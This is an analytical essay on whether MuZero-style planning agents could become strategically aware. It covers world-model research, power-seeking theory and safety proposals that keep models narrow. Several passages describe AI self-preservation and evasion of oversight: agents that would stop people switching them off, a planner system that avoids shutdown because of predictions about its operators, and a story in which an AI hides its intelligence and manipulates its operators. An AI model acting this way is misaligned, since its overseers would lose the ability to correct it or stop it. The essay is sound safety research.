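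EfficientZero predicts the *value prefix*, which is the total reward over several steps, instead of each separate reward. In Pong, for example, predicting that a motionless paddle will miss the ball is easier than predicting the exact frame in which the point is lost. Removing the consistency loss lowered performance more than any other change. EfficientZero's overall gain over MuZero varied by game. It scored 414 in Breakout against MuZero's 48, but the two scored almost the same in Ms. Pacman and exactly the same in Freeway.

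To see what the loss had changed, Ye and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a decoder to their latent states. They could recover the current screen with or without the consistency loss, but imagined screens only with it. This test is cleaner than the decoder study of Go and Atari models because the decoder could not influence the network. The failure without the loss doesn't prove that the information was gone, because the unrolled latent states may have drifted into a region that the decoder could not decode, as in MountainCar.

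Suppose an operator is visible in a corner of the screen but has no effect on the reward. If the representation function encodes the operator, the consistency loss trains the dynamics function to predict whether the operator will still be there. But the representation function can leave the operator out, because its own output is the target. The loss trains the model to predict whatever the latent state contains, but doesn't determine what the latent state should contain.

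### Predicting the picture

A reconstruction loss removes this freedom by requiring a decoder to reproduce the observation from the latent state, so leaving out anything visible increases the loss. The increase is tiny for a small object, such as the ball that the decoder left out in Breakout. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a second term for the largest error at any pixel, which is just as large for a small object as for a big one.

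Predicting averages also leaves some of the environment's behaviour undetermined. In the earlier machine example, the machine starts with probability 0.7 and the operator stays with probability 0.9. Suppose the screen has two lamps, one that lights if the machine starts and one that lights if the operator stays, and the model predicts their brightness with squared error. Its best predictions are 0.7 and 0.9, the average of the four possible screens. These averages fix two of the three free numbers for each combination of state and action, or 16 of the 24 in the whole transition model. The other 8 describe how often the two events happen together, which doesn't affect the predicted brightness. A model that generates complete possible screens has to get these right too.

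The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learn a model that predicts observations and then practise inside it. They don't search a tree before each move, so they are not MuZero-style agents. The first Dreamer was not clearly better than MuZero when data were scarce. On three simulated control tasks that Ye and colleagues report, it scored 326, 314 and 246, against 219, 493 and 542 for MuZero and 813, 952 and 942 for EfficientZero. These agents differ in many other ways, but predicting observations evidently did not guarantee good control.

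*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a much larger system with two billion parameters. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and make tools in an open world. One network learns to compress each frame and restore it, even when up to 90% of the frame is hidden. A second learns to predict the compressed frames that follow the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It generates each new frame from random noise in four steps, so it produces one possible future rather than a blurred average of many.

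Dreamer 4 learns to predict rewards and imitate the players' actions only after this training. It then freezes the world model and improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play. In MuZero, by contrast, rewards, values and policies shape the model from the start. Dreamer 4's world model also predicts frames from past frames and actions alone, and its design prevents the current task from directly affecting these predictions.

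Dreamer 4 was tested on finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Without practising in the real game, it succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long runs. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine the diamond, in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3. A person also attempted 16 tasks inside the learned model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model.

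The Dreamer 4 model captures much of the game, but its context covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items in its predictions sometimes change without cause. It also learned from other players' recordings, which contain nothing about the computer that would later run the agent. The upper limit from information theory applies too, however accurately the model predicts the picture.

### New levels and new tasks

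Better pictures matter more if they also help an agent in unfamiliar situations. Anand and colleagues tested this for MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games whose levels a program generates. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Besides reconstruction, they tried a *contrastive* loss, which trains the model to distinguish a real later frame from an unrelated one, and a *self-predictive* loss, which is similar to EfficientZero's consistency loss. The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible in each game:

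| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (no model) | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model, but no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with the self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The two losses that don't require the model to reproduce an image helped more than reconstruction did. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed only a third of the experience to match the plain version's final score. These gains depended on varied training data. The extra losses barely helped agents trained on only 10 levels, but they made a large difference with 100 or more.

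Anand and colleagues also decoded the latent states, without letting the decoder influence the plain MuZero network. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's current latent state contained the precise position of the player's character, but its prediction five steps ahead did not. Adding a reconstruction loss preserved the position in that prediction. Because the character's position affects its future rewards, plain MuZero had failed to learn something its own objective required, and predicting the picture helped it do so. Some of the benefit of these losses may therefore come from better learning of what affects reward, rather than from learning things that don't.

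New tasks were harder than new levels. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up an object or pushing it. The researchers trained MuZero on 10 or 45 of them, and then tested it on others without further training:

| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% |
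| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% |

Reconstruction made no clear difference. The models may still have been good, because an agent still has to learn what earns reward in a new task. But Anand and colleagues also suspect that the training data and the loss contributed to the result. The data came from play aimed at the old tasks, and the loss may emphasise whatever mattered to those tasks. If so, an agent that must pursue new goals needs training on a wider range of goals as well as a more detailed model of the scene.

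### What many goals require

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences.

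The bound given earlier on the error in the extracted transition probabilities holds even if the agent sometimes fails, and it tightens as the agent masters longer goals.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. In the machine example, when the machine is off, the operator is present and the agent works, the next state is "running, operator present" with probability 0.63. Suppose that a researcher wants to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can begin by working and then, in ten later attempts from that same situation, reach "running, operator present" at most r times. Or it can begin by waiting and reach that state more than r times. The best choice depends on r:

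| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Work |

An optimal agent switches from waiting to working at r = 6, which happens only if the probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 attempts, it switches at 63, which narrows the range to 0.625–0.635. The researcher learns this without looking inside the agent.

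*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that much simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success is again 0.63, the probability of two successes in a row is 0.397, of one failure 0.37, and of three successes in a row 0.25. An optimal agent will therefore prefer two successes to one failure, and one failure to three successes. These two choices already place the probability of success between 0.618 and 0.682.

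Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

An agent with one goal reveals far less about its environment. If the only goal is to keep the machine running, a policy that depends on the current state chooses between working and waiting in each of four states, so only 16 such policies exist. The transition model has 24 free numbers, so a wide range of environments must share the same best policy. MuZero's value predictions contain more information than its choices do, but they can still be equal in any two states that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward.

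The theorem also covers only what counts as part of the environment. An agent that could bring about any reachable chess position on request would have to know a lot about chess, but it would not need to know anything about an operator, because none of the requests would involve one.

Even if the environment includes the operator, a permanent shutdown violates the theorem's assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. The bound is also loose for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, six times the probability itself, even for an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 stages. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent whose choices imply that an interruption this rare never happens.

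Hidden operators are a further difficulty. The result's extension to partly observed environments still defines goals by the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals concern only observations, the result no longer holds in general. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the transitions.

Finally, Richens and colleagues emphasise that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires such planning.

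### Learning from text

Language models have a richer objective and much broader data. Their basic training task is to predict the next piece of text, and the text they learn from describes computers, companies, software developers and the training of AI systems. Facts about operators can lower a language model's loss even when they are useless for playing chess. For example, if knowing that developers retrain faulty systems raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next word from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss on that word falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

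This gives a language model some information about people and machines before it acts as an agent. As an agent, it may also have to pursue many different goals, because users can state new ones in words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the theorem by Richens and colleagues to argue that such agents need world models. It notes that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on how they choose actions, and it trains a language model to predict how text environments will change. An agent can use this model as a separate simulator, or a single model can both predict and act.

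General knowledge about AI systems is different from knowledge of one's own situation. An article about how developers retrain a model describes some other model, usually an earlier one, so a language model has to connect the description with itself to use it. Its developers can help by stating its name and circumstances in later training or in its instructions. These statements link the model to its physical or social position, which nothing in MuZero's inputs or training does, but they don't ensure that the model will use the link when it plans.

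Language models also sometimes fail to recognise a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. In the off-switch test by Çağatan and Zhao, a model from the Qwen family mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. Its training text presumably included many descriptions of off switches, but nobody had told the model that this tile was one.

### When the operator is in view

For a MuZero-style agent, whether training rewards predictions about an operator depends on the observations and the targets together. If the operator has no effect on the agent's original rewards, the possibilities are:

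| Observations and training | Does training reward predicting the operator? |
|---|---|
| The operator leaves no trace in the input | No, whatever the loss |
| The operator is on the screen, with MuZero's own loss | No |
| The operator is on the screen, with a consistency loss | Only if the latent state already encodes the operator |
| The operator is on the screen, with a reconstruction loss | Yes, as part of the picture |
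| The operator is on the screen, and some goals concern the operator | Yes, including how the agent's actions affect the operator |

The first change that matters is to what the agent observes, and training on a wider range of goals matters more than reconstructing observations in finer detail. Reconstruction can teach a model that a person-shaped patch tends to move towards a desk. To represent that the person can stop the agent, the model also needs examples of stopping. To represent what the agent can do about it, the model needs data in which different actions lead to different responses.

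If a camera showed the agent's server, a reconstruction loss would train the model to represent the server even if it had no effect on reward. The model would still not represent that this server computes the agent's own predictions and choices. Training would favour learning that connection if some goals depended on it, such as finishing a task after the operators have moved the agent to another machine.

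None of the experiments included an operator who could interrupt or retrain the agent. Ye et al. and Anand et al. measured scores in games and simulated control tasks. Hafner et al. measured scores in Minecraft and added a few predictions of real robot video. Richens et al. used an environment of 20 abstract states. The claim that broader observations and goals would make a MuZero-style agent represent its operators therefore rests on the theory and on the analysis of the agent's loss.

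## Whether a MuZero-style agent can be strategically aware

What a MuZero-style agent represents depends on its observations, its targets and the range of its goals, so no single verdict on strategic awareness covers every agent of this kind. For the original MuZero, the case for "no" is short:

1. A planner is strategically aware only if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.
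2. MuZero plans with its latent model.
3. The latent model covers only the game.
4. Nothing in the game amounts to power over people or the real-world environment.
5. MuZero is therefore not strategically aware.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness. The program's code shows that MuZero plans with its latent model. The search also uses a few other inputs, such as the list of legal moves, but none of them describes anything outside the game.

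The claim that the latent model covers only the game is easier to doubt, because it is about what a trained network has learned. The claim is a well-supported inference from MuZero's inputs and loss, but nobody has confirmed it by inspecting the network.

The argument requires only that no representation of power over people affects MuZero's predictions. If the latent state contained some trace of an operator, but that trace didn't change the predicted results of imagined moves, the search could not use it to compare plans, and the definition would still exclude MuZero. This weaker premise is hard to dispute, since no reward in MuZero's training ever depended on power over people.

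The remaining premise, that the game contains no real power, holds for chess, Go, shogi and Atari but not for every task. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. A MuZero-style agent could do this job. It would have to model the grid, and control of a grid is a form of power over the real world. So the argument applies to MuZero as DeepMind trained it, but doesn't show what the same algorithm would learn on other tasks.

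### Two test questions

As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether a planner's models would let it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

MuZero cannot answer questions in words, but we can check whether its model could produce the relevant predictions. DeepMind's researchers measured how much stronger MuZero becomes in Go when it searches for longer, so they partly know how computing power affects its play. MuZero's model cannot predict this gain because the search budget is not among its inputs.

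A small change to the design would let the model predict, in one narrow case, whether more computation would help. Suppose the program could see a chess clock and had an extra action that ran another 800 simulations and used up some of its time. The model would learn to predict when a longer search helps, such as in a complicated position, and when it is useless, such as when only one move is legal. It would still have no basis for predicting how much a second computer would help, or for working out how to get one.

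The question about shutdown doesn't fit the model's format, because no chess move represents resisting an operator. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent can learn what happens after it steps on the button, but a person who understood the situation could also predict what would happen if the operators unplugged the machine or deleted the program.

### Power inside the game

MuZero's model covers something that resembles power. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. In chess, a queen and mobility both fit this description. AlphaZero's network contains information about both, and MuZero learns from the same kind of targets.

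Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal measure. They attach rewards to states and ask how well an agent could do from a state s, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

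Suppose the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state, which leads only to itself, receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2. If an agent can move to any of n states and stay there, it picks the one with the highest reward, and its POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two states and 0.9 for nine.

Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork in a path. The left branch leads to ending A, and the right branch lets the agent choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings, and the best ending is on the right in four of them.

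One illustration is Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If the player turns towards a nearby ghost, the game ends in a single terminal state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward therefore avoids the ghost.

In chess, POWER differs from the value that MuZero learns. Checkmate ends the game, so the position after it has a POWER of 1/2, lower than that of the positions most other moves lead to. But MuZero's reward depends only on the result, so a mating move is at least as good as any alternative, however few options it leaves. MuZero learns how useful options are for winning, which doesn't require computing their average usefulness for other objectives.

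Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Like the earlier result about trained agents in new situations, this concerns optimal policies. It gives no reason to think that MuZero's search would avoid a shutdown that its model does not represent. Their results cover only finite, fully observed environments, and they acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal.

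Agents in a game can also learn to take control of resources. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight. They learned to barricade themselves with blocks, and later to take the ramps away before the seekers could use them to get in. A planner with an accurate model of this game would represent what it gains by restricting its opponents.

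We could therefore speak of strategic awareness relative to an environment, and MuZero would have a good deal of it in chess. This usage is reasonable, but it doesn't support the same worries, because a program that learns to restrict its opponent's bishops learns nothing from this about restricting the people who run it.

### Degrees of awareness

Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so someone might suggest that MuZero has a very small amount. Other systems help show what a small amount would look like. Carlsmith (2021) thinks that self-driving cars lack strategic awareness, though he hadn't looked into them closely. As he understands them, the cars plan long routes on a simple map and predict what others on the road will do over the next few moments. Such a model includes people, but only their movements. The model of an agent that runs a power grid would include something people depend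 on, but might leave out the people.

Each of these models covers part of what the definition requires. A planner becomes more strategically aware as its models cover more kinds of power over the real world and predict their effects more accurately. MuZero doesn't model any kind of real-world power, so a more accurate model of chess does not make it more strategically aware.

Carlsmith also counts a system as strategically aware if it comes close enough to having such models that the difference wouldn't affect our predictions of its behaviour. This might seem to make it easier for MuZero to qualify, because the contents of its latent state would matter less.

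MuZero is still not strategically aware. If a strategically aware program expected its operators to switch it off after a match, it might prolong the match. MuZero may also take longer than necessary to win, but only because a slow win has the same value as a fast one. Announcing a shutdown would not change its play, because the announcement would not be part of its input. Its moves are easier to predict by treating it purely as a chess player than by assuming it is trying to stay switched on.

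The agent with the button fails the tolerant standard when the button moves. An agent that reliably dealt with unfamiliar off switches, guards and power cuts would meet that standard, regardless of its latent states.

### A narrow planner in a larger system

A planner without strategic awareness can also be part of a system that has it. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs pursues the company's earnings by itself, but together they plan with strategic awareness.

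The same could happen with a MuZero-style planner. Suppose it schedules jobs on a company's servers and rates two schedules at 0.90 and 0.80. A language model then checks both and predicts a 30% chance that the higher-rated schedule would lead operators to shut the whole system down, which would reduce that schedule's value to 0. Its expected value falls to 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, below 0.80, so the system picks the other schedule. The system has avoided a possible shutdown because of a prediction about people, although the planner's model contains only servers and jobs.

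Testing the planner alone would miss this, so in a later essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith applies the analysis of dangerous agents to a modular agent as a whole. The agent's strategic awareness depends on whether its predictions about people influence its choice of plan. Pairing MuZero with a language model that only wrote commentary on its games would not make the combined system strategically aware.

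### Inferring the world from the game

A deeper objection to the claim that MuZero's model covers only the game is that a capable enough mind might work out from the game what kind of world the game comes from, and perhaps that people are running it on a computer.

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) is an animated version of a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008 to show how much a mind could infer from very little data. Humanity represents an AI in the story, and aliens in another universe represent its operators. Stars begin to change in brightness, one per second, and people realise that the changes spell out a picture. Another picture follows every ten years. From a handful of them, scientists work out the physics of the aliens' universe, and later the psychology of the aliens, who think far more slowly than people do. Humanity hides its intelligence, persuades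 the aliens to give it access to their internet, and gets a laboratory there to mix proteins that build tiny machines.

MuZero has plenty of data by comparison. Each picture in the story has about 4.2 million bits. One of MuZero's Atari frames has 96 × 96 × 3 × 8 = 221,184 bits, at 8 bits per colour value, so about 19 frames contain as much raw data as one picture. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game.

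However much data a mind has, it can infer something only if the data is related to that thing. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, which also keeps MuZero from detecting an operator whose presence has no effect on the games.

Fixed facts are harder to exclude. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, notes that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Atari games contain much more, in their numerals, ladders, gravity and controls that suit a human hand. The three colour values of each pixel are a clue to how human eyes work. A mind that compared all possible worlds could learn a good deal about the makers of these games, so the information limit on MuZero's activations answers only part of the objection.

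A better answer comes from how MuZero learns. The scientists in the story already knew physics, statistics and their own psychology, and they wanted to know who was sending the pictures. MuZero starts without that knowledge or that question. Once its model predicts what a ladder does, adding the person who drew the ladder to the model doesn't improve any prediction that the training rewards. The search doesn't help answer the question either, because it uses all its computation to compare moves.

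Whether a more capable MuZero would be strategically aware depends on how it was made more capable. Carlsmith doubts that there is one definite thing an "omnipotent MuZero" would be, and suggests asking about a particular process of improvement instead. Running more simulations would search the same model more thoroughly, and training a larger network on the same games would make it more accurate about those games. Neither change would add a training incentive to represent MuZero's makers. Training on text or on a much wider range of tasks might add one, but it would also change what the agent's model has to cover.

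This answer is weaker for an agent that has to learn many unfamiliar games, because such an agent would benefit from knowing what game designers tend to do, such as placing a key where a player can reach it. Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to people. Still, the agent could learn that keys usually open doors without representing anyone who put them there. Game scores alone would not give it the further reason it needs to represent the designers as people who can switch it off.

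The story also depends on the aliens giving humanity a way to reply and then access to their internet. If a chess program somehow inferred that its operators existed, it could still only choose legal moves. It might send signals through its choice of moves, but someone would have to notice and act on them.

### Self-awareness and the search for rogue plans

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) treats agency as a combination of six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Self-awareness here means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. MuZero plans very well without this understanding, which is a good reason to list self-awareness separately from planning.

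Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness doesn't mention the self, but both test questions do. A model trained on history and news could accurately predict what happens to governments that gain power, yet contain nothing about the system it belongs to. The system couldn't use such a model to plan how to gain power itself. MuZero predicts its own future moves and rewards, but its predictions don't place the player in a wider world. To plan for power, an agent needs to connect its own actions with a model of that world.

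Carlsmith's later essay gives a longer list of what has to be true before an AI system "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The conditions for agency and motivation apply to the original MuZero as follows:

| Condition | Does MuZero meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can search over plans and choose between them by some criterion | Yes |
| Planning determines what it does | Yes, through the visit counts |
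| It carries its plans through | Mostly; it plans again at every move, but with the same reward |
| Its search includes plans for going rogue | No |
| It chooses plans for their outcomes | Yes, for results or scores |
| Its time horizon is long enough to gain power and use it | Only to the end of the game |

In Atari, the horizon is even shorter in practice. With a discount of 0.997, a reward 330 decisions away, or 22 seconds of play, counts for 37% of its full value.

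The essay adds that going rogue must also look better to the system than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has to weigh the money and a life on the run against her present job, her moral scruples and the chance of getting caught. An AI system with broad models might make a similar comparison and decide against seeking power. MuZero never makes this comparison because its search does not include seeking power as an option.

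MuZero can't plan against its operators because its model doesn't include them. This protects them only while the model leaves them out, so MuZero's good behaviour towards them is no evidence of how a similar agent would choose if its model came to include them.

### Keeping models narrow on purpose

Some researchers have proposed using this kind of ignorance as a safety measure. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on AI systems that do not model people. One of their reasons is that people can check the work of such a system more reliably. They imagine asking a powerful AI system to design a city's public transport. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to the people checking it but works badly.

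To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system produces 100 designs, and all 10 of the good ones pass the audit. If the system has no model of people, perhaps 5 of the 90 bad designs also pass by chance, so a design that passes has a 67% chance of being good (10/15). If it has learned to please the auditors, perhaps 40 bad designs pass, and the chance falls to 20% (10/50).

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A faulty system can do more harm if it has a good model of human psychology, because it could use the model to manipulate people or hide what it is doing. They acknowledge that auditing is still a problem without such a model, because developers who keep rejecting systems whose flaws they notice may eventually keep one whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure on a system that optimises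 directly for approval.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a system might find new materials or solve problems in biology without learning how to deceive anyone.

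MuZero supports one part of this proposal, since it shows that a program can plan at a superhuman level with no apparent model of people. But it learned in games with exact rules and an automatic score. A transport system has neither, and its purpose is to serve people, so even specifying the task is difficult without describing them. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this as a serious obstacle.

Hubinger also notes that a system that reasons only about its permitted problems could still create another model that reasons about other things. For example, an engineering system might design a learning program as the solution to a problem, and limiting the original system's knowledge would not limit what the new program learned. Hubinger thinks developers would have to prevent the system from developing any internal search of this kind, or ensure that any such search considered only immediate results.

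Narrowness also makes an AI system less useful. STEM AI might bring enormous economic benefits, as Hubinger observes, but it could not help make other AI systems safe, because that problem involves people. It could therefore speed up the development of dangerous technology without improving anyone's ability to control it. Carlsmith similarly expects demand for AI systems that can handle business, military and political strategy, which require a model of power. The later essay, however, argues that a large amount of useful intellectual work probably does not require Carlsmith's dangerous kind of agent.

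Close supervision can also make an agent less narrow. If people inspect an agent's reasoning and lower its reward when they dislike what they find, their reactions become part of what the agent has to predict. Training would then favour an agent that models its supervisors, which the designers wanted to avoid. The designers could inspect the agent without letting the results influence training, but they would lose the corrections that make supervision useful.

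*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would understand the world broadly, including that people can lie or be mistaken, but would have no goals and almost no freedom to act. Its only output would be its best estimate of how probable something is under given conditions. MuZero, by contrast, has goals and chooses actions but lacks this knowledge of the world. Connecting the two would remove both safeguards, because MuZero's search could then compare plans using Scientist AI's predictions about people and power.
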